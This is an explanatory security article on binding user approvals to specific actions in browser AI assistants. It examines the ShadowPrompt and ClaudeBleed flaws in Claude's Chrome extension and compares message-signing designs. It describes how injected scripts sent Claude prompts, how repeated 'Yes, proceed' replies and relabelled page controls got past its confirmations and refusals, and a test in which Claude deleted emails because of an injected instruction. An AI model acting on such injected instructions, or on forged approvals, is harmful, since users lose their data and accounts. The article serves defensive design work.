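# Binding user approvals to specific actions in AI assistants: authenticated extension messages and one-time tokens

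## How a browser assistant takes instructions and asks for permission

A browser assistant is an AI system that acts for its user inside a web browser by opening pages, filling in forms, sending messages and downloading files. Many of these assistants are extensions, small programs that a user adds to a browser such as Chrome. Some steps are hard to undo, so the assistant asks the user before taking them. An approval is the user's recorded consent to a proposed step. Binding an approval means building the software to ensure that the consent comes from the user, covers only the step the user saw, and expires once that step has happened. This work became more urgent in 2026, when researchers showed that other scripts could send instructions to Anthropic's Claude extension or answer its approval prompts.

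As a running example, suppose a user has a webmail account open at https://mail.example.test and asks the assistant to email the file report.txt to boss@example.test.

### From the request to the sent email

An extension consists of several programs with unequal powers, and the request passes through most of them. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, call the service worker the extension's privileged core. It runs in the background, outside any web page, and can use every browser function allowed by the manifest, the file in which the developer declares what the extension may do and on which sites. Chrome starts the service worker in response to events such as an incoming message and stops it after a period of inactivity. Content scripts are the extension's code inside web pages. They can read and alter the page, but must message the service worker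 to do most other things.

The user types the request into the extension's side panel, a strip beside the web page. A side panel has access to all of Chrome's extension functions, according to Google, and can stay open while the user moves between tabs. A content script reads the webmail page and passes the text to the service worker. The extension then sends that text and the user's request to the language model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers.

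The model does not touch the mailbox. It returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the extension's ordinary code then carries the call out or refuses it. Leaving aside the subject and body, the call in the example might look like this:

```
tool:        send_email
account:     https://mail.example.test
to:          boss@example.test
attachment:  report.txt
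```

An action is one such call, including its tool, all its arguments and its target. Before running an action, the extension checks whether its rules require approval and, if so, shows the user a prompt. Once the user agrees, the extension sends the email, either through the mail service's programming interface or by operating the web page as a person would. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists a browser permission for the second method, called "debugger", which lets Claude click buttons, type text and take screenshots. The extension then returns the result to the model, which reports to the user or proposes the next action.

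How often the prompt appears depends on a setting. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. The older version of the side panel works differently: the user approves a plan that names the websites and the approach, and Claude then works alone within that plan, apart from sensitive steps.
- In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews its own actions for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user only when it needs to. This is the default in the newer side panel.
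- In "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions automatically.

In the default mode, the assistant could send the email to the boss without asking the user, and the model would review the email instead. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

A user can allow one action, or all actions on a website from then on. The second option is a standing grant, an approval that covers a class of later actions. Even under a standing grant, Claude asks again before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information into a page or grants an authorisation. Anthropic also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, which seems to conflict with its description of "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask.

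### What a web page and an extension share

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a page's address. For the webmail page these are https, mail.example.test and 443, the default port for https. A script on a page from one origin cannot normally read a page from another. However, every script a page loads runs with that page's origin, including code written by another company.

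A page's own scripts run in one JavaScript environment, the main world. Content scripts normally run in a separate one, the isolated world, where the page's scripts cannot read their variables. Both worlds share the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live representation of the page. Google's *Content scripts* illustrates this with a button. The page and the extension each define a variable named "greeting", with different values, and each attaches code to the button that displays its greeting. One click displays both greetings.

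The *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, calls the isolated world a "soft boundary" that slightly protects an extension from the page and from other extensions, and says its main purpose is to prevent clashes between variable names. The page and the content script also run in the same operating-system process, so an attacker who takes over that process could reach the content script's data and the browser functions open to it. Google's *Message passing* therefore tells developers to assume that an attacker may have written any message from a content script, and to limit the privileged actions that such messages can trigger.

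### Two routes from the page to the extension

A task for Claude in Chrome can also start outside the side panel, from Anthropic's desktop application, its programming tool Claude Code, or a schedule. A vendor may also want its website to communicate with its extension, for example so that a button on the site opens the assistant with a task already filled in. Chrome offers two ways to do this.

The older method in web programming is to relay a window message. A script on the page uses `window.postMessage` to post a message to the page's own window. The content script listens there, inspects each message and forwards it to the service worker. Google's sample code checks only that the message came from the same window and carries an expected label, and any script in the page can satisfy both checks.

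The other route leaves out the content script. The developer uses the manifest setting `externally_connectable` to list the web addresses whose pages may contact the extension. A page at one of those addresses can then send a message directly to the service worker, and the browser attaches the sender's address to it. According to Google's reference for the setting, without it no web page can connect, but every other installed extension can. If the developer adds the setting but names no extensions in it, no other extension can connect. Google's messaging guide offers a pattern that covers all websites, but the reference marks the same pattern as invalid. A short list is the better choice for an assistant in either case.

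The service worker gets better information through the direct route than through the relay because the browser supplies the address and the page cannot alter it. It is harder to judge how reliably that address identifies the sender.

### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. Suppose a stranger falsely tells the caretaker of an apartment block that he lives in flat 12 and has locked himself out, and the caretaker opens the door with his master key. The stranger didn't need to have or steal a key, because the caretaker, who was allowed to use the master key, used it for the wrong person.

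The term comes from a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

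Every component had worked as intended. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would then pass the permission along with the file's name, and could pass only permissions they had.

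A browser assistant is in the same position as the compiler, but more is at stake. It works in the user's logged-in accounts, on many origins at once, and reads text from the user, web pages and other programs. A script on a recipe site cannot read the user's mail, but its author may only have to get the assistant to read it.

### Four attackers

Whether a defence works depends on where the attacker starts, and four starting positions cover the cases that matter here.

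An attacker may get a script into a website that the assistant's developer trusts, through a flaw in the site or third-party code it loads. The script runs in the main world with the site's origin. It can read and change the page, post window messages, and use the direct route if the site is on the extension's list. It cannot read the service worker's memory or draw in the side panel.

A hostile extension that the user has installed can do just as much without any flaw in the website. It needs permission to run on the site, which Chrome presents to the user as permission to read and change data there. The Chromium project says that such an extension can trivially run code in the page's main world, and does not count this as a security bug because the extension could already change everything on the page. Hostile extensions get into Google's store. Seetharam and colleagues examined 5,551 extensions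 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025, and found 154 malicious ones (nearly 3 per cent) that nobody had reported before. The researchers chose this category because criminals were exploiting it, so the figure is not a rate for extensions in general. However, typical users install 8 to 12 extensions, and the attack needs only one of them to be malicious.

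A misled assistant is a different problem, because every message is genuine. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email or a web page, the assistant reads them, and the model mistakes them for part of its task. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, from August 2025, describes a test in which an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Across 123 test cases, such attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode that skipped most confirmations, so they measure the model's resistance and provide little evidence about the value of asking for permission. They are also more than a year old. In the running example, a misled assistant might propose sending report.txt to an address from a hostile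 email, and the proposal would reach the approval prompt through the proper channel.

Finally, the attacker may have code running on the computer with the user's own privileges. Browser-level defences do not address this, and even perfect approval checks in an extension are useless if the attacker can rewrite the extension. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* places such attacks outside Chrome's threat model because the attacker can replace the browser's program files, change its configuration and read any data the user's account owns. Microsoft's Edge team takes the same position in *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, which covers both other software running alongside the browser and a person at the keyboard.

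### What an approval has to establish

When the service worker is about to send the email, it has an action to perform and a record that counts as approval. It must check four things before relying on that record.

- Who asked? The request should come from the user, or from a program that the user has authorised to make it. An injected script on a trusted site can produce a message with the same wording.
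- Did a person agree? A click on "Allow" is evidence of consent only if other scripts could not have made it.
- To exactly what? The user agreed to send report.txt to boss@example.test. If the recipient or the attachment changes between the prompt and the sending, the user has not agreed to the result.
- For how many uses? Consent to one email should not send a second, whether an attacker presents the old approval again or the software simply retries after an error.

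These questions are independent. If a misled assistant proposes the wrong recipient, the first question still has a valid answer, because the user did start the task. Protection then depends on the user noticing the address in the prompt. With a standing grant for the webmail site, the answers to the last two questions are so broad that they exclude almost nothing on that site.

A few standard cryptographic tools can help software tie a user's approval to a specific action. One is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. Changing one letter of a recipient's address gives a different digest, and if the hash function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

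A shared-key authentication code is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key recomputes the tag, and if the two match, the message came from a key holder and nobody altered it on the way. Because either party could have produced the tag, it cannot settle a dispute between them over who sent the message.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone with the public key can check signatures but not make them. Signatures and authentication codes both prove that something used a key, but not that a person was present, because a program with access to the key can use it without anyone there.

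A nonce is a value used only once, often a long random number. If each message must include a fresh nonce covered by its signature or authentication code, and the receiver keeps a list of the nonces it has already accepted, the receiver can recognise and refuse a copied message.

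## Why the website a message comes from does not identify its sender

An extension can check the address that the browser attaches to a web page's message and still end up serving the wrong party. Suppose the vendor's website has a button that opens the assistant, and a message arrives from that site asking the assistant to email report.txt to boss@example.test. Three facts about the message matter:

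- The origin is the website whose page sent the message. Chrome supplies this.
- The script is the code on that page that sent it. It could belong to the vendor, to a supplier whose code the vendor loads, or to another extension that the user has installed.
- The person is whoever wanted the email sent. The vendor's button code normally runs because the user clicked, but another script may have set it off.

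Researchers reported two flaws in Anthropic's Claude extension in spring 2026. In ShadowPrompt, the extension accepted messages from too many origins. In ClaudeBleed, the origin was correct, but another extension's script was running there.

### What Chrome reports about a sender

Chrome passes the extension a record called `MessageSender` with each message. *browser.runtime*, part of Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, lists nine fields in this record, all optional.

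| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `url` | The address of the page that opened the connection, or of the frame if the script runs in a page embedded in another page |
| `origin` | The origin of that page or frame, which can differ from `url`, for example on a blank page |
| `tab` | The browser tab, if the connection came from one |
| `frameId` | 0 for the main page in a tab, a positive number for an embedded frame |
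| `documentId` | A unique identifier for the loaded document |
| `documentLifecycle` | The document's stage of loading or unloading when the connection opened |
| `id` | The ID of the extension that opened the connection, if any |
| `nativeApplication` | The name of the desktop program that opened the connection, if any |
| `tlsChannelId` | An identifier for the page's encrypted channel, if the extension asked for it and it is available |

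For a message from a web page, these fields identify the website, tab, frame and document it came from. They do not identify which script in the document sent it, who wrote that script, or anything the user did. According to MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, the same interface sets `url` to the page's address when the sender is a script running in a web page, whether that script is a content script or one of the page's own.

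An extension can use the `id` field to catch some messages from other extensions, but not all. If another extension sends a message from its own service worker, the receiving extension can check the ID and refuse the message, as Google's sample code does. However, a message from another extension's script in the page's main world carries the page's address and no extension ID.

A tenth field naming the script would help only a little, because scripts in the main world can replace each other's functions. A hostile script could therefore make the vendor's own code send the message.

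### ShadowPrompt: too many trusted origins

Koi, a company that monitors browser extensions for businesses, found ShadowPrompt when the Claude extension had more than 3 million users. The extension had a message handler for a demonstration that new users see. Any page on claude.ai or its subdomains (addresses ending in .claude.ai) could send this handler a text prompt, and the extension would pass it to Claude as though the user had typed it.

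One subdomain, a-cdn.claude.ai, hosted a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from bots) made by a supplier, Arkose Labs. The extension therefore treated the supplier's code like Anthropic's own pages. Koi found an old version of the CAPTCHA still online that accepted window messages without checking which website sent them, and displayed text from those messages without first removing any code in it. A hostile website could load this old version in an invisible frame, run a script inside it, and send Claude instructions without the user doing anything beyond visiting the site.

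Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a version that accepted these messages only from exactly https://claude.ai. Koi tested it three days later and found the attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the flaw in the CAPTCHA still endangered people using older versions of the extension. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on 19 February, and Koi published its findings in March.

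Chrome had given the extension enough information to refuse these messages. The reported origin was a-cdn.claude.ai, and the frame number would have shown that the message came from an embedded frame. The extension used neither fact because its rule was too loose. Developers can easily write such a rule, since Google's example manifest entry for web pages allows every subdomain of example.com. Google's sample handler refuses one blocked address and accepts everything else that the pattern allows. An exact list of permitted origins is safer because a supplier's component or a forgotten file on a subdomain gets no access by default.

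Anthropic's fix was right for this flaw, but it left the handler in place, so any script running on https://claude.ai itself could still send Claude any prompt.

### ClaudeBleed: the right origin, the wrong script

LayerX, a browser-security company, reported ClaudeBleed to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. It had tested version 1.0.69 of the Claude extension, which was then five days old. LayerX's researchers wrote a small extension that ran a script in the main world of claude.ai. The script sent a prompt to the demonstration handler, and the Claude extension carried out the prompt.

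Setting the two cases beside the intended use shows why the January fix could not help.

| Case | Whose script sent the message | Origin that Chrome reports | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Anthropic's | https://claude.ai | Main page |
| ShadowPrompt | An attacker's, inside the supplier's CAPTCHA | https://a-cdn.claude.ai | Embedded frame |
| ClaudeBleed | Another extension's | https://claude.ai | Main page |

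A stricter rule about origins can block ShadowPrompt and still allow the intended use. This doesn't work for ClaudeBleed, because Chrome reports the same origin for it as for the intended use, so refusing one would mean refusing the other. According to LayerX, the extension relied on the origin and could not verify who was running code there, which made Claude a confused deputy.

In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider, sent an email on the attacker's behalf, and copied source code from a private repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It also summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an external address and deleted the sent message. A script with access only to claude.ai could not do any of this alone.

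The attack script could not see into the side panel, so the researchers had to repeat their requests and look for outside effects, such as an email arriving. Claude also consistently refused some actions, including sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. The researchers got past such refusals by changing text on the page so that a sharing control looked harmless. Claude judged the action by the labels the researchers had written, and no other check tested whether those labels matched what the control did.

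LayerX ran these demonstrations itself. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’ AI* and SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* describe them but report no independent test. Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment, but it told LayerX that it was already tracking the same issue. That supports the central claim about the handler, but not each of the four results.

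Other products have had the same weakness. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security reached the assistants in five Chromium-based products, including Claude in Chrome, by running its own code in the one web page that each assistant accepts commands from.

### A "yes" that fits any question

Claude was supposed to ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. LayerX found that a script could send "Yes, proceed" repeatedly until Claude went ahead, even when Claude had asked for a specific or structured reply. LayerX concluded that confirmation depended on the state of the conversation rather than the user's intent, and that nothing firmly bound an approval to a particular action.

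In the running example, Claude might ask whether to send report.txt to boss@example.test. An approval bound to that action would record the tool, account, recipient, attachment and text of the email, and the extension would check the email against this record before sending it. "Yes, proceed" contains none of these details, so the same message could also approve deleting the whole mailbox, and it could be reused the next day.

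LayerX does not say how many repetitions it needed or how often the method failed. It also inferred its explanation from Claude's behavior. Perhaps the language model evaluated whether a reply was good enough, and repetition eventually led it to accept one. In that case the remedy is much the same. Ordinary program code should compare the approval with the action, because persuasion has no effect on it.

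Binding alone would not have stopped this attack, because the script that made the request could also answer the question, with a detailed approval as easily as a vague one. The extension also needs evidence that the answer came from the user. In *ThisBash Escape*, a disclosure about another Claude feature, Weizman argues that a logged-in web session is not by itself evidence that the user authorised a command.

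### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic replied to LayerX on 28 April, calling the report a duplicate of an earlier one. It said it had already prepared a fix that would remove the affected message handler in a coming release. Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May. According to LayerX, this version added approval prompts instead of removing the handler. LayerX published its findings on 7 May, according to @IT's *Claude拡張機能に深刻な脆弱性 無権限でAI操作を乗っ取り可能* (2026), a Japanese news report.

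The update helped by requiring Claude to show a prompt in the side panel before it opened, operated or summarised a page. LayerX accepts that a hostile extension could not approve these prompts directly, because page scripts cannot reach the side panel.

The extension had two modes at the time, "Ask before acting", which was the default, and "Act without asking". LayerX describes two remaining problems:

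- If the user had chosen "Act without asking", no prompt appeared and the original attack worked in full. The attacker's script could also find out whether this mode was on.
- If the user had chosen "Ask before acting", a hostile extension could still start a separate side-panel session that behaved much like the other mode. The Claude extension did not check how such a session had started.

The second problem is worse for users because the cautious setting did not protect them. LayerX argues that Anthropic had addressed the missing prompt but not its cause, since the extension still did not check who was sending it messages. LayerX seems right about the cause, but moving the user's answer out of reach of page scripts is a separate defence that authenticated messages would not replace.

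Anthropic made a further change in May. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that web pages could no longer send Claude their own text and could only choose from nine fixed tasks built into the extension. Three were practice prompts for new users, and three others had Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A hostile script could therefore still start a task that read private data, but could not write the instructions. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the list limited the tasks a caller could request but did not restrict who could request them.

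Manifold Security, another security company, reported in May that a script could still start the nine tasks on the fixed list with a forged click. Anthropic closed that report, saying that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". But according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had marked the internal report meant to cover the fix as resolved before 9 June. The journalists unpacked version 1.0.80, dated 7 July, and found that the click handler still lacked the check. They could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was on its way or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk. The July reports call the extension a beta, but Anthropic has since announced its full release in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

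### How far "zero permissions" is true

LayerX says that any extension could carry out the attack, even one with no permissions. This is correct in a narrow technical sense, because an extension's manifest can declare a content script that runs on claude.ai while leaving the `permissions` and `host_permissions` fields empty. Chrome for Developers confirms that this declaration needs no host permission, the kind of permission that lets an extension work with a site's data through the browser's more powerful functions.

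The same documentation, however, counts the list of sites for content scripts as a separate category of permission, and says that adding to the list or changing it triggers a warning. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that Chrome words its warnings as if the two kinds of site access were the same. Chrome shows these warnings when the user installs an extension and when an update needs more access. According to an older edition of the Chrome for Developers documentation, the warning names the site, so someone installing LayerX's test extension from a store should have seen claude.ai in it. The Hacker News states the condition more accurately when it says that the attacker needs an extension that can already run a script on claude.ai.

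The warning is weak protection for two reasons. First, Chrome merges overlapping warnings, so an extension with access to every website shows one general warning that does not mention claude.ai. Second, when an extension updates, Chrome disables it only if the update adds warnings beyond those the user has already accepted. A harmless extension with access to every website could become malicious in an update, after a sale or a break-in at the developer's company, and the user would see no new warning about site access.

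Since Chrome 70, users have been able to limit an extension to particular sites, or to pages where they click to allow it. *User controls for host permissions*, from Chrome for Developers, says these limits also apply to content scripts. A user could keep every other extension off claude.ai, though those extensions would then not work there. This would have blocked LayerX's route, but it depends on each user knowing about the risk and changing a setting for every extension with broad access.

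So "zero permissions" overstates how easy the attack was, and "any extension" should read "any extension with access to claude.ai". The central complaint still holds, because a user who accepts a warning about claude.ai has agreed to let the extension read and change that site, not to let it send email from Gmail.

### LayerX's recommendations

LayerX asks Anthropic to make five changes:

- Authenticate messages between the web page and the extension, for example with signed requests.
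- Use the `externally_connectable` setting to admit trusted extensions by their IDs, instead of admitting websites by their origin.
- Bind each approval to a specific action.
- Bind each approval to a one-time token.
- Design the approval process so that nobody can replay an old approval.

Authenticated messages and a shorter list of permitted callers both help ensure that a request comes from a permitted sender. Binding an approval to a specific action limits it to what the user agreed to, and one-time tokens are a common way to prevent replay. LayerX gives no designs for any of these measures and tested none of them on the Claude extension.

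The list omits two requirements that LayerX's own experiments point to. The first is that the user give approval on a surface that other scripts cannot reach. In "Ask before acting" mode, the side-panel prompt stopped the attack until the researchers found a way around it. The second is that the prompt describe the action's true effect. Claude accepted a sharing control with a harmless label, and binding an approval to "click this button" would be of little use if the attacker had written the button's label.

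## Signing the messages between a page and an extension

The first remedy LayerX recommends is signing requests. This helps only if an attacker can't get a signature, which depends on who holds the signing key. A web page is a poor place to keep the key, because a hostile script there, as in ClaudeBleed, can use whatever the vendor's own code can use.

A developer could design the channel in at least five ways:

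1. The page signs each request with a secret that it shares with the extension.
2. The page signs with a key that the browser will use on request but will not reveal.
3. The vendor's server signs, and the extension checks the signature with a public key built into its code.
4. The extension's own content script collects the request from the page and passes it on through a private connection.
5. The page cannot send instructions at all. It can only open the assistant's panel, where the user types.

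None of these designs stops code running with the user's privileges or a misled assistant, whose false instructions do not come through this channel. The comparison therefore covers a script injected into the vendor's website and a hostile extension with access to that site. Both can run code in the page's main world, so a design usually stops both or neither.

In the examples below, the vendor's website is https://assistant.example.test. A page there asks the extension to email report.txt to boss@example.test.

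### A secret in the page

In the simplest design, the vendor's server gives the same random key to the page and the extension when the user logs in. The page sends the request text, a timestamp, a nonce and an authentication code computed from all three with the key. The extension recomputes the code and refuses the message if the codes differ, the timestamp is too old or the nonce has appeared before.

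This would have stopped ShadowPrompt, because a script on another origin could not have read the key. But an exact origin check stops the same attack with much less work.

The design does not protect against a script running in the page, which can read the key and compute valid codes. Hiding the key in a private variable does not solve this, because another script may replace the browser functions that the vendor's code calls and receive the key from those calls.

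A password in a login form is also a secret in a page, so passwords provide good evidence here. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after a password manager fills one in. Any script in the page can then read the password, whether the script came from the website, a library, another extension or an attacker. This happens even without malice. The paper cites an analysis of 100,000 popular websites that found tracking scripts collecting passwords on at least 2 to 3 per cent of the pages.

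Gautam and colleagues also collected 101,414 extensions from Google's store in August and September 2022 and read their manifests. They found 12,576 that could insert scripts into any web page, 55 of which had at least 500,000 users. Through a different permission, 4,169 extensions could read the contents of requests that any page sends to a server. Of these, 1,410 could not insert scripts, so a page that sends its secret to a server exposes it even to some extensions that cannot run scripts in the page.

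These counts are four years old and measure what extensions could do, not how many were hostile. The researchers think the hostile share is probably small. The number of powerful extensions still matters, because an attacker may take over an extension whose current owner is honest.

A website can limit which scripts its pages run by sending the browser a Content Security Policy, a list of permitted sources. The policy makes it harder to inject a script, but it doesn't reliably keep out a hostile extension. Chromium deliberately lets extensions bypass it because it considers them more privileged than the pages they work on.

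### A key that scripts can use but not copy

Browsers can create a signing key and mark it non-extractable, so that scripts on the site can sign data with the private key but cannot read it. In this design, the page registers its public key with the extension when the user sets up the assistant. Each message contains the request text, a nonce issued by the extension, the time, and a signature over all three. The extension checks the signature with the registered public key, then checks the nonce and the time.

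The closest precedent is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a standard for access tokens. An access token is a string that lets a program use an online account, and anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. DPoP ties the token to a key pair, so a program must also prove that it can sign with the private key. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9449*, a thief who copies only the token cannot use it if the private key cannot be extracted.

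However, InfoQ's *The DPoP Storage Paradox* points out that a script injected into the page can call the browser's signing function and get a valid proof without extracting the key. It also criticises the DPoP standard for not specifying where a browser application should keep its key.

DPoP is still worth having for access tokens because a thief could otherwise use a stolen token from any computer until it expired. Non-extractable keys force the attacker to keep working through the victim's browser. This helps an assistant much less, because web pages can reach an extension only from inside the user's browser. An attacker who can send the extension a message is therefore already in the browser where the key works.

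The nonce does stop a script from signing a stock of messages in one visit and using them later, after the user has removed the hostile extension, because the script has to be running when it asks for the signature. Registration is another weak point, because a hostile script can register its own public key if the extension accepts whichever key the page offers first.

### What it takes to hide a secret from the page

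Gautam and colleagues found a way to keep a password from both page scripts and other extensions, but they had to change the browser. In their design, which builds on an older proposal by Stock and Johns, the password manager fills the form with a random stand-in, and the browser replaces it with the real password just before sending the form to the website. The original proposal did not protect against hostile extensions that read outgoing requests, so Gautam and colleagues moved the replacement to after the last point where extensions can see a request's contents.

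They built this into Firefox and the password manager Bitwarden, then attacked it with page scripts and with extensions that had full access to the request functions. None of these attacks got the password. Login requests from the modified and ordinary browsers were identical on 554 of the 573 sites tested, or 97 per cent. Most failures were on sites whose scripts transform the password before sending it, which doesn't work if the scripts have only the stand-in. Replacing a password added about 0.44 seconds to a request.

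The tests also showed that hiding the password from page scripts was not enough to protect it. A script can change where a form is sent and submit it without a click. If it sent the form to a page on the same website that displayed what it received, the real password could come back where the script could read it. The researchers called this a reflection attack. The password manager therefore has to check the destination and the name of the form field before it lets the browser substitute the real password.

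The researchers then protected FIDO2, a login standard in which a device such as a security key holds a private key and signs a challenge from the website. Page scripts and extensions can interfere with the challenge or the answer as they pass through the page. In the new design, the server puts the real challenge in a part of its response that the browser removes before any script or extension can see it. The page handles dummy values, which the browser replaces with the real ones when it sends the challenge to the device and the answer to the server. Existing attacks could log in as the user once, or register the attacker's device on the account. The defence stopped both, which had worked without it. Websites would need to change two or three lines of server code.

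An extension developer cannot copy this design because it depends on the browser's internal code, but a company that makes both the browser and the assistant could. The researchers asked people who work on browsers about adopting their password defence, and those who replied were open to the idea but could not say when anyone would have time for it. A password manager company told the researchers that it currently advises blocking every extension except the password manager. An employer could likewise block every extension except the assistant, if its staff can do without the others.

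### A signature from the vendor's server

The vendor can keep the private key out of the browser by signing each request on its server. The extension then contains only the public key, which is safe to publish. A full exchange for the example would go as follows.

1. The page tells the extension that it wants to make a request. Chrome attaches the page's origin, frame number and document identifier.
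2. The extension checks that the origin is exactly https://assistant.example.test and that the message came from the main page, not an embedded frame. It creates a random nonce, records it with the document identifier, and returns both to the page.
3. The page sends the request text, nonce and document identifier to the vendor's server. The browser adds the user's session cookie, the value that keeps the user logged in.
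4. The server checks the session and decides whether it is willing to sign this request. If so, it computes a digest of the text and signs the statement below.
5. The page sends the request text, the statement and the signature to the extension.

```
key:        vendor-key-7
recipient:  the extension's ID
account:    user-4821
nonce:      the value from step 2
document:   the identifier from step 2
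request:    digest of "Email report.txt to boss@example.test"
expires:    30 seconds after signing
signature:  made with the server's private key over all lines above
```

The extension then makes these checks, and refuses the request if any of them fails:

- The signature is valid under the built-in public key named in the statement.
- The recipient is this extension, and the account is the one signed in to it.
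- The nonce is one that the extension issued and has not yet accepted. The extension marks it as used before going on.
- The document identifier matches both the one recorded with the nonce and the one that Chrome attached to the message in step 5.
- The digest of the text it received equals the digest in the statement.
- The statement has not expired.

The extension passes the text to the model only after that. An attacker cannot change the email's recipient after the server signs the request because the digest would no longer match. Without the account line, an attacker could log in to their own account, have the server sign a request there, and deliver it to the victim's extension. Any limits or alarms on the victim's account would then miss the request.

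The document identifier ties the request to one loaded page. According to MDN's *Work with documentId*, a page gets a new identifier whenever it loads or reloads, while a tab or frame keeps its number when the user moves to another page. An extension that relied on frame numbers alone could therefore mistake a new page for the one that requested the nonce. However, the identifier stays the same when a site changes its address and content without loading a new document, as many web applications do. A page also gets its old identifier back when the user presses the back button and the browser restores a stored copy. In that case, the expiry time stops an old request from becoming usable again.

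Web services already sign messages in a similar way. *RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) defines signatures and authentication codes for chosen parts of an HTTP message. sysdesign-wiki's *HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421)* lists optional fields for creation time, expiry, a nonce and the key's identity, which closely match the statement above. Messages to an extension do not use HTTP, so a developer could reuse the method but not the format.

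The IETF standard's security section describes two risks that apply here, "Insufficient Coverage" and "Signature Replay". If the server signed the nonce and expiry but left out the request, a script could attach any text to a valid signature. If the extension did not record used nonces, a script could submit the same signed email twice.

### When another script asks the server to sign

A hostile script in the page can carry out the whole exchange itself. It requests a nonce from the extension and then sends a request to the server, and the browser attaches the user's session cookie. The request appears to come from a logged-in user on the right website, so the server signs the message. Every check in the extension then succeeds, because the account, document, digest and expiry are correct.

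The server has become a second confused deputy. The usual protection against forged web requests is for the server to put an unpredictable value in the page and require it with each request. This stops other websites, which cannot read the page, but it doesn't help here either, because a script in the page can read the value.

Server signing therefore doesn't stop the injected script or the hostile extension if the server signs every request from a logged-in page. But it does let the vendor control which requests are signed and keep records of them. The server could sign only certain kinds of request, limit how many it signs for one account, or require the user to log in again first. The vendor could also stop signing a dangerous kind of request within minutes of learning about a flaw. After ShadowPrompt, this could have protected people who had not yet updated the extension, if their versions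 already checked signatures.

To get these benefits, the vendor has to run a signing service, protect its key and arrange for extensions to accept a new key before the old one is retired. If the service fails, no task can start from the website. The vendor also sees all requests, though with most assistants it would see them anyway when the model processes them.

### The extension's own script as the endpoint

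The extension can rely on the browser instead of cryptography to identify its own content script. The script runs in an isolated world that page scripts can't access, and from there it opens a port, which is a two-way connection to the service worker. Chrome attaches the sender's details, so messages on the port need only a type and the request text.

The service worker checks that the connection arrived through the event for the extension's own components, that the sender's extension ID matches its own, and that the page has the right origin and is not an embedded frame. Google provides separate events for connections from web pages and other extensions, so an outside caller cannot trigger the internal event by imitating the format of a message. The port closes when the page unloads, so a new page has to open its own.

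These checks show that the extension's content script sent the message, unless an attacker has taken over the process that runs the page. But the page can pass the user's request to the content script only through the shared DOM, as Google notes, and any script in the page can send a request the same way. The content script would then forward a hostile request over a private connection.

A message port can't reliably extend the private connection into the page. The content script would have to pass one end of the port to the vendor's code through the shared page, where a hostile script may be listening. Chrome can run the content script before any of the page's own scripts, but this doesn't rule out interception, because a hostile extension can request the same timing.

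This design stops a page script from connecting directly to the service worker's internal handler, but it doesn't stop the injected script or the hostile extension from supplying the instruction. It is better suited to reading pages, because the content script can report what is on the page and the extension can treat that report as untrusted instead of as a command from the user.

### A page that can only open the panel

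The fifth design removes the instruction from the message. The page can send only one fixed value, such as "open panel". The extension checks the origin and refuses any message with additional fields. If both checks pass, it opens the side panel in the user's chosen mode with an empty text box, and the user types the request.

An injected script or a hostile extension can still send this message, but neither can use it to tell the assistant to email a file. The message needs no secret because it gives its sender no useful authority. The extension must still control how the panel starts. If a message could select the mode or resume an earlier task, a script could use it to bypass the user's cautious setting, as LayerX did after Anthropic's first fix.

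Chromium's *The browser process should not handle messages from web content* similarly tells the browser's developers that they must assume any message from a website is malicious. It warns that it is difficult to build functions that remain safe when given malicious data. The rule concerns Chrome's most privileged process, not extensions, but the reasoning carries over well to an assistant, whose service worker can act in all of the user's accounts.

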